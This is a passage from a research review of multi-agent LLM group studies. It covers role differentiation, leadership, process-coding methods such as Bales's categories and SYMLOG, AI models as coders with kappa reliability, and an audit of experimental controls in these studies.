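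They tested whether the two patterns go together in 31 groups of three to six students who met weekly for three weeks. They measured each pattern with two sets of questions. The patterns correlated at about 0.4 when both measures used the same questions, but at −0.02 and −0.22 when they used different questions, so the correlation probably came from the shared questions. Finding two distinct leaders in a group is therefore weak evidence about whether the other members have distinct roles.

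### What counts as a role

In Bales's account, the best-liked member keeps behaving differently from the task leader, partly because of how the task leader behaves. This suggests three tests of a role. Members must differ from one another, the differences must last, and they must depend on the group, so that the same member would behave differently in another group.

The third test separates a role from a style by checking whether a model's behavior depends on what the other members do. A model might be the group's technical specialist if it lists software tools only when nobody else has, but listing them in every conversation is a style, even if no other member does it.

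### Seven models in one chat

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) is the most detailed study of roles among agents. Seven models shared a group chat: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. In most series, they had to plan a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. The two-line system prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, told it that it was in a group chat, and listed the other agents. It did not mention roles.

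The experiment had 12 series with different conditions, and its 208 runs produced 13,786 messages. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, coded every message with substantial agreement, and a code counted only if both had applied it. Five codes describe an agent's behaviour:

- writing fewer than 15 words with no substance, such as "Got it."
- commenting on the conversation itself
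- assigning a task to another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies
- agreeing with another agent by name

An agent's profile is the share of its messages that received each code. To compare two profiles, *a* and *b*, El Kandoussi used cosine similarity:

Σ *a_i b_i* / (√Σ *a_i*² × √Σ *b_i*²)

The result is 1 if two agents show the same mix of behaviours and 0 if they have none in common. For a simple example with two codes, say that one agent assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another assigns tasks in 10% and agrees in 40%. Their similarity is

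(40 × 10 + 10 × 40) / (√1,700 × √1,700) = 800 / 1,700 = 0.47

A third agent that assigns tasks in 20% of its messages and agrees in 5% does both half as often as the first, yet their cosine similarity is exactly 1. The measure therefore can't detect an agent that leads and agrees twice as often as everyone else.

The table shows the average similarity between members in six of the series.

| Group and prompt | Runs | Average similarity |
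|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, two-line prompt with neutral names | 21 | 0.56 |
| Mixed group, no list of other agents | 15 | 0.56 |
| Mixed group, no name for the agent itself | 15 | 0.68 |
| Mixed group, real model names | 21 | 0.77 |
| Uniform group, eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 |
| Mixed group, empty prompt | 15 | 0.89 |

Members of mixed groups were clearly less alike than members of uniform groups. The 95% intervals for average similarity were 0.48 to 0.65 in mixed groups and 0.80 to 0.89 in uniform groups. The result didn't depend on Kimi K2, which often failed to respond and wrote an unusual number of short, empty messages. Without it, the averages were 0.55 and 0.85.

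El Kandoussi concludes that mixed groups need a little social information before their members differentiate. Either the agent's own name or the list of other agents may be enough. Removing the list made no difference, and the increase in similarity to 0.68 after removing the agent's own name could be chance. Only the empty prompt made the profiles as similar as those of copies. Part of that effect may come from the codes, since an agent can't assign a task to a peer or agree with one by name without knowing a name.

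With real model names, all the agents mentioned more technologies, assigned fewer tasks, and agreed less. No model became dominant. A name such as GPT-OSS 120B reveals both the model's developer and its size, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Names may also lead agents to take sides. In the leader-election game of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the prompt told each agent which model family it belonged to, sometimes falsely. One agent described the election as a race between a Qwen-led coalition and a united GPT front.

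### When a member fails

Each mixed group also had an eighth member, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting company had withdrawn. Whenever its turn came, an error notice appeared in the chat instead of a message. El Kandoussi wanted to see whether the others would make up for the missing member, as people in teams often do.

Agents responded to the failure 13 times, in six of the 21 baseline runs. Eight of these responses only noted that the failed agent was absent. In two, another agent took over some of its work, and in three, an agent reassigned its tasks. No agent responded in the other 15 runs, though the paper describes the responses as a degree of built-in fault tolerance.

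The rate was higher in some other series than in the baseline, which had 0.6 responses per run. It was 2.4 with real names and 3.5 when the agents spoke in shuffled order. The 12 series produced 166 responses in total. Some had little to do with filling a gap. In one, Llama 4 Scout answered the error notice as if a colleague had written it, thanking the failed agent for the "heads up about the model decommissioning" and promising to look at the recommended alternatives.

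The failed agent also never did any work, so it had no role for the others to take over. A better test would let an agent contribute for several rounds, remove it, and then check whether another agent took over its work.

### Applying the three tests

The mixed groups pass the first test, because their models differed on all five codes by more than chance would explain. Members of the uniform groups differed much less, but these groups differed from the baseline in two ways: they used copies of a single model, and they had no failing member. El Kandoussi tested copies of only one model, and copies of another might have differed more.

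There isn't enough evidence to apply the second test, though two of the series could have provided some. One ran for 20 rounds instead of the usual 11, which could show whether an agent that assigned most of the tasks early on was still doing so at the end. Another shuffled the speaking order, which could help separate the agent's own tendencies from the effect of speaking first. But El Kandoussi gives no similarity scores for either series. The paper charts how often each code occurred in each round, which shows how the conversation changed but not whether each agent kept its own profile.

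On the third test, style explains the results at least as well as roles do. The paper averages each model's baseline profile over runs. If Kimi K2 writes many short messages in every run, with the same companions and prompt, its average profile will be distinct whether or not the group influenced it. The results from the uniform groups also suggest style. If discussion alone pushed members into different roles, eight copies of one model should have become less alike, but their similarity stayed at 0.85.

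El Kandoussi argues for roles mainly from a control in which each model worked alone. In that control, 4.2% of messages received any of the five codes, compared with 64.3% in the baseline groups, and four of the codes never appeared. But an agent alone has nobody to agree with or give a task to, so two of the codes could not occur, and a third, commenting on the conversation, had little opportunity to. The code for naming technologies gives a more useful comparison, because an agent can name them when alone. Agents did so in 39% of messages in groups and 4% alone. Being in a group therefore changed what the models wrote, but a change that affects every member isn't evidence that they took different roles.

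Swapping members would be a stronger test. Suppose Maverick assigns tasks in 30% of its messages in the original group. The experimenter could then put it in one group with another model that assigns many tasks, and in a second group where no other model does. If Maverick stays near 30% in both, assigning tasks is part of its style. If it falls to 5% in the first group and rises to 50% in the second, its behaviour depends on what the others leave undone. The experimenter could also remove Maverick from the original group and see whether a member that had rarely assigned tasks started to.

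### Differences between copies

Researchers can also apply the third test to groups of identical agents. These agents start with the same model and prompt, so any lasting difference between them has to come from what happens during the run, including chance.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. Agents could move one step at a time and talk to others nearby. The prompt gave them no task. In one run, an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and told the others it was making space. Takata and colleagues call this an altruistic role.

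However, they picked this agent out of 20 after watching the run, and one agent in 20 may leave more often than the rest by chance. Their other observations suggest that roles were not fixed. Agents sent invitations on the way to the bar, talked about waiting when they were outside in a group, and wrote excitedly when they were inside. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different times, so its location explains the differences between its messages better than a role does.

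*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests statistically for lasting differences between agents. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't talk or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

The game rewards a division of labour. If the target is 203 and all ten agents guess 20, the sum is 200. If they all move up to 21, the sum is 210, and the group can go back and forth without reaching 203. The group succeeds if nine agents stay at 20 and one goes to 23. Groups of people solve this game by specialising: some members adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

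Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts and tested whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better when it allowed each agent its own typical level and rate of change. He also shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but removes any consistent differences between agents, to show what the results would look like without those differences.

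With a plain prompt, the agents differed only through random variation and temporary drift. When each agent had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music, the differences became stable. Stable differences appeared in more groups when the prompt also asked agents to think about the others' guesses. However, the success rate did not differ significantly among the three prompts.

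Riedl argues that the last prompt turned small differences between personas into complementary roles. But the experimenter supplied the personas, and also suggested roles by telling agents in that prompt to "Consider what roles other agents might be playing" and to complement them. The plain prompt is the fairest test of whether copies develop roles by themselves, and Riedl found no lasting roles with it.

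Longer simulations have produced more differentiation. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents settled into an almost complete and stable division of labour, even when they started with equal skills. But the simulation has a built-in mechanism for social coordination, so agents that only talk to one another may not do the same. The six agents in *OpenLife* (2026), a long-running deployment, also diverged in what they wrote about and did, but the paper says this was "not a stable personality".

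### Leaders that nobody appointed

Human groups produce leaders more reliably than any other role. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for leadership in 707 runs of teams made up of copies of Qwen3.8-27B. Each team had 2 to 32 agents, which worked for 12 hours on problems such as writing faster code for graphics chips. Every agent could post on a shared forum, and none had an assigned role or a manager.

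In 149 runs, the agents wrote at least eight instructions addressed to a particular teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of these. The most directive agent typically wrote about a third of a run's instructions. All five exceptions involved small teams working on the same problem, which was to locate the source of groundwater contamination by finding nine numbers.

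Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full. Agent 4 in a team of five had just found a promising set of values when agent 2 thanked it and divided up the next steps. Agent 2 then directed the search for about five hours. It declared some directions off limits to everyone, settled a disagreement by running a single test, and wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates. According to the submission records, the others did what they were told. After agent 2 told agent 4 to wait, agent 4's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes.

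This case does better on the three tests than the mixed groups do. Agent 2 behaved differently from its teammates for hours, and since they were all copies with the same instructions, the difference must have come from the course of the run. But this is one transcript, chosen because it had a leader. It also isn't clear that having a leader helped. The team's best score was 60.3 when agent 2 took charge, 67.9 at agent 2's last post and 73.05 at the end. The final score ranked fourth among the ten teams of that size.

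The agents copied one another's habits more often than they took on different functions. On the groundwater problem, once one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same. In one nine-agent run, after an agent submitted a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes.

Outside the laboratory, investigators of a 2026 incident also saw some agents direct others, although no one had assigned the agents roles. But Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, describes this delegation as temporary and fragile, not as a stable rank.

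### Appointed and elected leaders

Developers can also appoint a leader. Wang and colleagues gave some teams a manager that assigned work and collected reports. These teams did worse than teams without a manager on all three problems reported. On the groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. But workers in managed teams couldn't communicate with one another, so missing information may explain the worse results as much as having a manager does.

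In Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, agents chose their leader by vote. Groups of eight or 20 agents shared a resource, such as fish in a lake, which grew back after each harvest unless they had taken too much. Each game lasted up to six rounds. In groups with elections, four candidates each proposed a policy at the start of a round, and the other agents voted. Each agent then privately decided how much to take. The leader saw the true figures, reported on them and opened a discussion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

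Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups with no leader and made the resource last 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and made the resource last 35.5% longer.

The groups with leaders also differed from the leaderless groups in their members' personas. The experimenters gave candidates personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral voters. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the altruistic candidate and the "prosocial" candidate (who aims to maximise the group's reward) each took fewer than five units per round. At the average rate of regrowth, an agent could take 6.25 units from a full stock without running it down. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having members instructed to hold back, whoever wins the election.

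The advantage of elections over fixed leaders also depends on who the fixed leader is. When the prompt asked GPT-4o agents to be truthful, groups with elections harvested an average of 178.6 units, compared with 220.6 for groups with a fixed prosocial leader and 101.2 for groups with a fixed competitive leader. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad candidates out of office, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

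Losing candidates still took part in the discussion. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often other agents mentioned each agent or nominated it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates didn't score significantly lower than prosocial ones. The researchers treat these counts as a measure of influence, but agents may also mention a competitive member to criticise how much it took.

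An election gives one agent a distinct function, but the software defines that function and the experimenter supplies the candidates' personalities. Testing whether holding office changes an agent would require comparing what the same candidate harvests and says in rounds it wins and rounds it loses.

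## How group talk is coded in people and in agents

Researchers must define leading and giving way before they can report that one agent led a discussion and another gave way. Most studies of agents avoid this problem by comparing answers before and after the discussion. By 1950, social psychologists had a method for studying the talk itself, called process coding, in which observers sort what members say, unit by unit, into defined categories.

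### Bales's twelve categories

*A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (Bales, 1950) introduced Interaction Process Analysis, the best-known scheme for coding group talk. Its unit is the single act, the smallest piece of behaviour that a trained observer can classify. An act is often a simple sentence, but longer sentences contain several. For example, someone might say that a problem the group discussed yesterday is complicated, difficult and perhaps impossible to solve. An observer following the manual, *Interaction Process Analysis* (Bales, 1950), would record four acts: a reminder about yesterday and three judgments.

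Each act goes into one of twelve categories, which fall into four areas. The table also shows how often they occurred in the first 22,970 acts that Bales scored, in groups ranging from nursery school children to college faculty.

| Area | Categories | Share of acts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reactions | 1 shows solidarity, 2 shows tension release, 3 agrees | 20.5% |
| Attempted answers | 4 gives suggestion, 5 gives opinion, 6 gives information | 56.4% |
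| Questions | 7 asks for information, 8 asks for opinion, 9 asks for suggestion | 9.6% |
| Negative reactions | 10 disagrees, 11 shows tension, 12 shows antagonism | 13.4% |

The observer also notes who addressed whom. If member 2 asks member 1 whether anyone has gone over the expenses, the observer writes "2-1" beside category 7. A remark to the whole group gets a 0 in place of the second number. Laughs, nods and sighs count as acts too.

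Bales usually had two observers sit behind one-way mirrors and write their scores on a moving paper tape. A trained observer recorded 10 to 20 acts a minute, and an experienced one might record more than twice as many as a beginner. Observers had to judge what an act would mean to the group member it addressed. They weren't supposed to judge whether an idea was new, relevant or good, because that takes more context than a single act provides. The scores therefore show who made suggestions but not whether those suggestions were right.

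Bales found that, on average, the members who performed the most acts also received the most, and that the most active member addressed the group as a whole unusually often.

### Sequences and dimensions

The paper tape kept the acts in order, so researchers could also study which acts tend to follow which, a method called sequential analysis. Disagreements made up 6.6% of the acts in Bales's data. Suppose that in one group they make up 20% of the acts directly after a suggestion. Disagreement is then about three times as likely after a suggestion as overall, which suggests that members are reacting to the suggestions.

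In 1979, Bales and his colleagues published a second system, SYMLOG (System for the Multiple Level Observation of Groups). The encyclopedia article *Observation Systems* describes its three dimensions: dominant or submissive, friendly or unfriendly, and task-oriented or emotionally expressive. An act can lean towards either end of each dimension or towards neither, which gives 27 combinations, or 26 without the one that is neutral on all three. If Joe orders Bill to stop contradicting him, the act is dominant, unfriendly and task-oriented. Bill's rebellious reply is dominant, unfriendly and emotionally expressive.

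A SYMLOG entry takes longer to write, so observers record only the acts that seem most important. Two observers may disagree because they recorded different acts, so researchers usually need five or more observers instead of two. Critics have also objected that the third dimension treats work and emotion as opposites. Direct observation of this kind has declined because it costs so much, and many researchers now ask people to rate group members afterwards.

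### What studies of agents record

Researchers can calculate harmful and beneficial adoption from just the agents' answers before and after the discussion, but those answers don't show what the agents did in between, or whether an agent that gave in publicly still held its own view.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents national personas and asked them survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately, joined a five-agent discussion, and then answered privately again. The researchers counted an agent as conforming when it voiced a teammate's opinion in the discussion but held a different one both before and after. This is close to the test that the experiments with named and secret ballots lacked, because it follows the same agent from its public statements back to its private answers.

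Some agents returned to their original opinions in private, but they may have done so by chance, because agents' answers were unstable even without opposition. In debates, 29.0% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start gave a different private answer afterwards, as did 53.5% of agents that had started as the only dissenter. In 15.6% of cases, the final private opinion had appeared neither in the agent's first answer nor in the discussion, which Baltaji and colleagues call confabulation.

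El Kandoussi coded whole messages in the study of seven models planning a delivery app. Five of the six codes made up an agent's profile, and the sixth marked responses to the failed agent. A message could receive several codes or none.

None of the six codes covers disagreement, which is a serious gap. In Bales's data, people agreed nearly twice as often as they disagreed (12.2% of acts against 6.6%). Comparing agents with people on this ratio would be a simple test of whether agents are unusually agreeable, but it requires counting both agreement and disagreement.

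In their study of teams with an expert, Pappu and colleagues used different codes for the turns of experts and non-experts. They could code a non-expert as deferring to the expert or proposing a compromise, and an expert as holding its position or adjusting it to suit the others. Deference meant adopting the expert's ranking "solely because of" the expert's authority. To apply that code, the coder has to know why the agent changed its mind, but an agent persuaded by the expert's argument might write the same words.

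Pappu and colleagues only counted the turns of each kind. Sequential analysis could also show whether compromises tend to come right after the expert has refused to change position, as happened in the Moon discussion they quote.

### One exchange, three schemes

Suppose three agents are ranking ten items for people stranded on a snowy mountain. The software has told them all that Agent-A is the expert. Agent-A has correctly put the stove second. In the first turn, Agent-B asks why the stove is so high and suggests eighth place. Agent-A disagrees and explains that the people can't melt snow for water without it. Agent-C says that Agent-A makes a good point, then suggests fifth place as a compromise. Agent-B replies, "Okay, that works."

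| Turn | Bales | El Kandoussi | Pappu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Agent-B | Asks for opinion; gives suggestion | None | None |
| 2, Agent-A | Disagrees; gives information | None | Expert holds its position |
| 3, Agent-C | Agrees; gives suggestion | Agrees by name | Non-expert proposes a compromise |
| 4, Agent-B | Agrees | Short message without substance | None |

Bales's categories give the fullest account, identifying seven acts in four turns. But they code the suggestions of eighth and fifth place the same way, so the coding doesn't capture the compromise or the fact that the agent being overruled is the expert.

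El Kandoussi's codes leave out the dispute. Agent-B's three words accepted the compromise, but anyone who saw only the codes would think that Agent-B had added something trivial and that Agent-C had sided with Agent-A.

Pappu and colleagues' codes capture the conflict between expertise and compromise, as they were designed to. No code fits the opening question or Agent-B's acceptance, since Agent-B neither deferred to the expert nor proposed the middle position.

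Comparing the answers would also show that the stove ended up three places too low. Asking each agent again in private could show whether Agent-A still thought the stove belonged in second place.

### How much coders agree

Coding is only useful if different coders classify the same talk in the same way. Bales identified three things observers can disagree about: where one act ends and the next begins, which category an act belongs to, and who performed it and towards whom. If each message is treated as one act, software that labels messages with their sender removes most disagreement about boundaries and participants, but coders still have to use judgment to choose the category.

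In Bales's main check, researchers compared how many acts two observers had put in each category. This can miss disagreements, because two observers may each count ten suggestions without having picked the same ten remarks. Researchers now more often compare codes item by item, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

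Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each applied the code at random, but as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For example, two coders read 100 messages and decide whether each one contains an agreement.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
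|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 messages. By chance, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the messages and no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so *p_e* is 0.60. Kappa is therefore

(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

or about 0.63, which sounds much less impressive than 85%.

The difference between percent agreement and kappa is larger for rare codes. If two coders agree on 94 of 100 messages and each applies a code to half of them, kappa is 0.88. If each applies it to only five, kappa falls to 0.37, because two coders who rarely use a code will agree on most messages by chance. Two people who checked 50 of Pappu and colleagues' conversations agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's codes 94% of the time. The strength of that result depends on how common each of the four codes was.

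### AI models as coders

El Kandoussi's two AI coders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with an average kappa of 0.78. The main results also held when a code counted if either model had applied it. One person then coded 609 of the messages, and El Kandoussi compared those codes with Gemini's.

| Code | Kappa, Gemini and Claude | Kappa, person and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Short message without substance | 0.94 | 0.93 |
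| Response to the failed agent | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Comment on the conversation | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Names technologies | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Assigns a task by name | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Agrees by name | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On the two codes that required the most interpretation, the AI coders agreed with each other noticeably more than Gemini agreed with the person. The two columns cover different numbers of messages, and a second person might have agreed with the AI coders. Still, we would expect this pattern if the two models interpret the text similarly to each other but differently from people.

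The human check also showed that the AI coding had systematically counted messages addressed to everyone by name, from Agent-A to Agent-H, as responses to the failed agent. El Kandoussi filtered these out, and the kappas in the table come from the corrected data. A high kappa can't rule out this kind of mistake, because agreement between the AI coders goes up when both make the same one. Bales warned in his manual that a team of human observers may similarly develop a "private consensus", and he recommended having three outside judges code about a tenth of the material.

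AI coders may also share biases with the agents they code. Neither El Kandoussi nor Pappu and colleagues used a coder from the same model family as their agents, which avoids the most obvious source of shared bias. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers train most of them to be agreeable. An AI coder might therefore mistake polite praise for the expert for deference. To test for this, researchers could have people and models code the same messages with and without the polite phrases, and see whose codes change more.

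Letting AI coders discuss difficult cases may not help. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), pairs of AI coders classified court cases, interviews and other texts separately, then discussed the items they disagreed on. They were more accurate when the codebook was shorter and when their disagreements were intense and remained unresolved. They proposed alternatives much as human coders do, but were worse at asking clarifying questions. A discussion between two coders is itself a small group debate, in which one may give way without a good reason.

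### Speech, chat and agents' messages

Some of the differences between how people's and agents' group talk is coded come from the talk being written, not from the use of AI. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) coded the online chats of 138 three-person groups that had to choose the best candidate for a job. Like El Kandoussi, it used the message as the unit of coding.

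| | Bales | Córdova and colleagues | El Kandoussi | Pappu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | People, face to face | People, in a text chat | Agents | Agents |
| Unit | Single act | Message | Message | Turn |
| Categories | 12 | 5 | 6 | 4, two for experts and two for others |
| Coders | Trained observers, usually two | Two people | Two AI models | One AI model |
| Reliability | Comparison of totals for each category | Kappa of 0.66 to 0.79 | Kappa of 0.70 to 0.94 between AI coders | 94% agreement with people |
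| Timing | Live, with recordings as a check | From the written chat | From transcripts | From transcripts |
| Participation | Members speak when they like | Members write when they like | Usually 11 rounds | Four rounds, random order |

The message is a reasonable unit for coding chat between people. Córdova and colleagues' participants wrote about nine messages each, and the example messages are mostly a single short sentence, such as "I can agree with A too". Agents often write several paragraphs at once. The longer arguments in Ko and colleagues' experiment averaged 254 words, or about 17 acts at 15 words per act. El Kandoussi's scheme counts a message once whether it assigns one task or six. Splitting messages into acts would fix this, and AI coders make it affordable. El Kandoussi paid about $200 to have two models code all 13,786 messages.

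Bales's observers scored each act before they knew how the meeting would end. A coder with a full transcript can reread an unclear remark, but may also interpret it based on what happened later. Showing the coder only the messages up to the one being scored would prevent this.

### Who speaks, and how much

The amount a person talks is one of the standard signs of dominance in human groups. *Observation Systems* equates SYMLOG's dominance dimension with the total amount of talking in Bales's earlier system. Researchers can summarise how unequal participation is with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

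*G* = Σ Σ |*x_i* − *x_j*| / (2*n*² *x̄*)

where *x_i* is the amount member *i* contributes, *n* is the number of members, *x̄* is the average contribution, and the sums run over every pair in both orders. It is 0 when all members contribute equally. If three members write 60%, 30% and 10% of the words, it is 0.33. The highest possible value for three members, when one writes everything, is 0.67.

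Unequal participation may also affect how well a group performs. Parke and Orasanu (2012), in *Portraying the Contribution of Individual Behaviors to Team Cohesion and Performance*, followed 24 teams of five people through simulated missions in Antarctica and on the Moon. Team members rated one another on 26 kinds of behaviour derived from SYMLOG. Teams with more unequal dominance performed worse (a correlation of −0.49). The ratings reflect how members saw one another, not how many words each one spoke. The correlation may also arise because teams that are doing badly come to rely on one person.

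Most experiments with agents can't measure how unevenly members talk. When the software gives every agent one message per round, the Gini coefficient for messages is 0 no matter how the agents behave. When it isn't 0, the cause may be technical. In El Kandoussi's baseline groups, Kimi K2 sent 124 messages instead of the expected 231 or so because of connection errors. Someone who saw only the counts might have taken it for a quiet member.

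Word counts still vary under fixed turns, but some models write at length in any setting. Researchers could better measure participation by comparing how much an agent writes in the group with how much it writes alone, or by letting agents decide when to speak. Pappu and colleagues tried a version in which agents could pass, but used it to compare accuracy, not participation.

Fixed turns also don't remove the effect of speaking first. In Baltaji and colleagues' discussions, the group's decision often followed the opinion of the agent that spoke first. A moderating agent chose the order, so part of the first speaker's influence came from the moderator. Shuffling the order every round, as Pappu and colleagues did, spreads the advantage evenly over many runs but doesn't remove it from any single discussion.

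In Baltaji and colleagues' experiment, the first speaker also often voiced an opinion that differed from its private one, although it had seen only who the other members were. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as conformity to expected opinions. A comparison with peers' answers would not have counted it as conformity, because no peer had answered yet.

### What agents make easier

Bales notes in his manual that observers can replay a recording but can't send "the actors" through the discussion again. People would remember the first attempt. With an agent, researchers can restore the exact text it had read, change one sentence and let it answer again, as many times as they like. They can also run a matched control in which the same agent reconsiders its answer without seeing its peers.

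Records of agent conversations are also more complete than records of human ones. Bales's observers had to note every nod and sigh as it happened, because a sound recording lost them. An agent receives only text from its peers, so a log of its context contains everything they sent it, and researchers can recode that log later with new categories. El Kandoussi published the transcripts of all 208 runs, so someone else could add the missing code for disagreement without rerunning the experiment.

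## Whether the effects survive stricter experimental controls

Careful coding can't make an experiment valid if its prompt tells the agents how to behave, or if the model recognises the experiment from its training data. That data almost certainly includes descriptions of Asch's line task, so an agent that reads seven identical wrong answers may be reacting to its peers or reproducing what people have written about that situation.

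### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how well researchers guard against such problems. The version of September 2026 covers 576 studies from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. Its title is an acronym for six criteria:

- Profile: agents should differ in background, personality or role. Agents that have only a name fail.
- Interaction: agents should react to what other agents actually do. A lone agent fails if the prompt simply tells it that ten peers chose option A.
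- Memory: agents should carry something over from one round to the next. Agents that act only once fail.
- Minimal control: the prompt shouldn't push agents towards the expected result. An instruction to show confirmation bias fails.
- Unawareness: models shouldn't be able to tell what the experiment is about. A prompt that sets out a textbook experiment usually fails.
- Realism: researchers should compare the results with data on people. A comparison with a mathematical model alone fails.

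The table shows the share of studies that met each criterion, leaving out those that gave too little information to judge.

| Criterion | All studies | Conformity | Polarization | Group decisions | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 81.0% | 95.5% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 58.1% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
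| Minimal control | 46.7% | 59.4% | 46.4% | 52.9% | 27.8% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 15.6% | 46.4% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 47.6% | 14.3% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six criteria. The true rates are probably lower than the table suggests, since researchers who don't publish their full prompts may have more flaws to hide.

To test unawareness of a study's purpose, the audit team gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told each model to forget the instructions and name the social phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases for conformity studies. A study failed the test if at least three of the six models identified the phenomenon.

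This test probably overstates the problem. The question reveals that the text may come from a social experiment, and a model that can name the experiment when asked may not identify it unprompted. The six models are also newer than most of the agents in the studies, so GPT-3.5 may not have recognised an experiment that GPT-5.6 recognises. In a pilot with older models, such as GPT-4o, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The team concludes that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, which the team had selected differently.

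The same six models also judged whether each prompt could steer agents towards the expected behaviour, and they flagged 50.6% of the prompts on average. According to the paper's abstract, these prompts "pre-determined the outcome", a stronger claim than the models assessed. The models disagreed widely, with Gemini 3.7 Flash flagging 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. Their agreement with human coders on 33 simulations was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.49), partly because the models often objected to personality traits that the humans considered legitimate.

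### Scripted peers and live ones

The audit team criticises studies of herd behaviour that paste peers' answers into a single agent's prompt, yet 97.1% of the conformity studies in their table pass the interaction criterion. The high pass rate is mostly due to how the team selected studies. The review included only studies that used language models as interacting agents, and the screening instructions excluded studies with only one agent. An experiment with invented peers has only one real agent, so many such experiments would have been excluded before coding. The coding rule was also lenient, because a study failed only if no agent's response affected any other agent.

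The 97.1% is therefore weak evidence about conformity research as a whole. Soffer and colleagues, Weng and colleagues, and Hussain and Nielbo all used scripted peers, so their experiments would fail the criterion. Asch's would fail too, because his confederates gave answers he had fixed in advance.

Scripted peers are still better for some questions because they let an experimenter change one peer's answer and keep everything else the same. Hao and colleagues used them this way to measure the effect of a second correct peer. But scripted peers don't revise their answers, so testing whether a group would correct itself requires live agents, like those in Batra and colleagues' debates.

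### Five experiments run again

The audit team also repeated five published experiments with changes meant to satisfy their criteria. The most relevant is a 2025 experiment on herd behaviour by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar. GPT-4o mini answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. In the original version, the prompt then listed an answer for each of the other agents. In the new version, the agent instead talked with its peers for four turns and then answered again. The peers were now agents too, but their prompts told them which answer to favour.

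The odds that an agent switched to its peers' answer were 1.54 times as high after reading the list as after the conversation. For example, if 40% of agents switched after a conversation, about 51% would switch after reading the list. The team says the effect vanished in some configurations and calls the original result "likely a methodological artifact", but an odds ratio of 1.54 is more consistent with a weaker effect than with none.

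It is also unclear which change weakened conformity. The conversation format hid the experiment's purpose, but it also removed the explicit list of peers' answers and required the peers to defend answers that were often wrong. A weak argument for a wrong answer may help an agent notice the mistake. Removing the list could also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B gave way far more often once Kumarappan and Mujoo added a sentence saying that its peers agreed. If the missing list explains the weaker effect, the original result is not an artifact and applies to any system that shows agents a list of their peers' answers.

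The other four experiments gave mixed results:

| Experiment | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Let agents infer relationships from conversation instead of stating them | Share of "balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
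| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Growth of a friendship network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | A few agents still attracted most of the friends |

The fake-news result is the most convincing because the team removed only one instruction and still found a clear gap after rewording the prompts. However, the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

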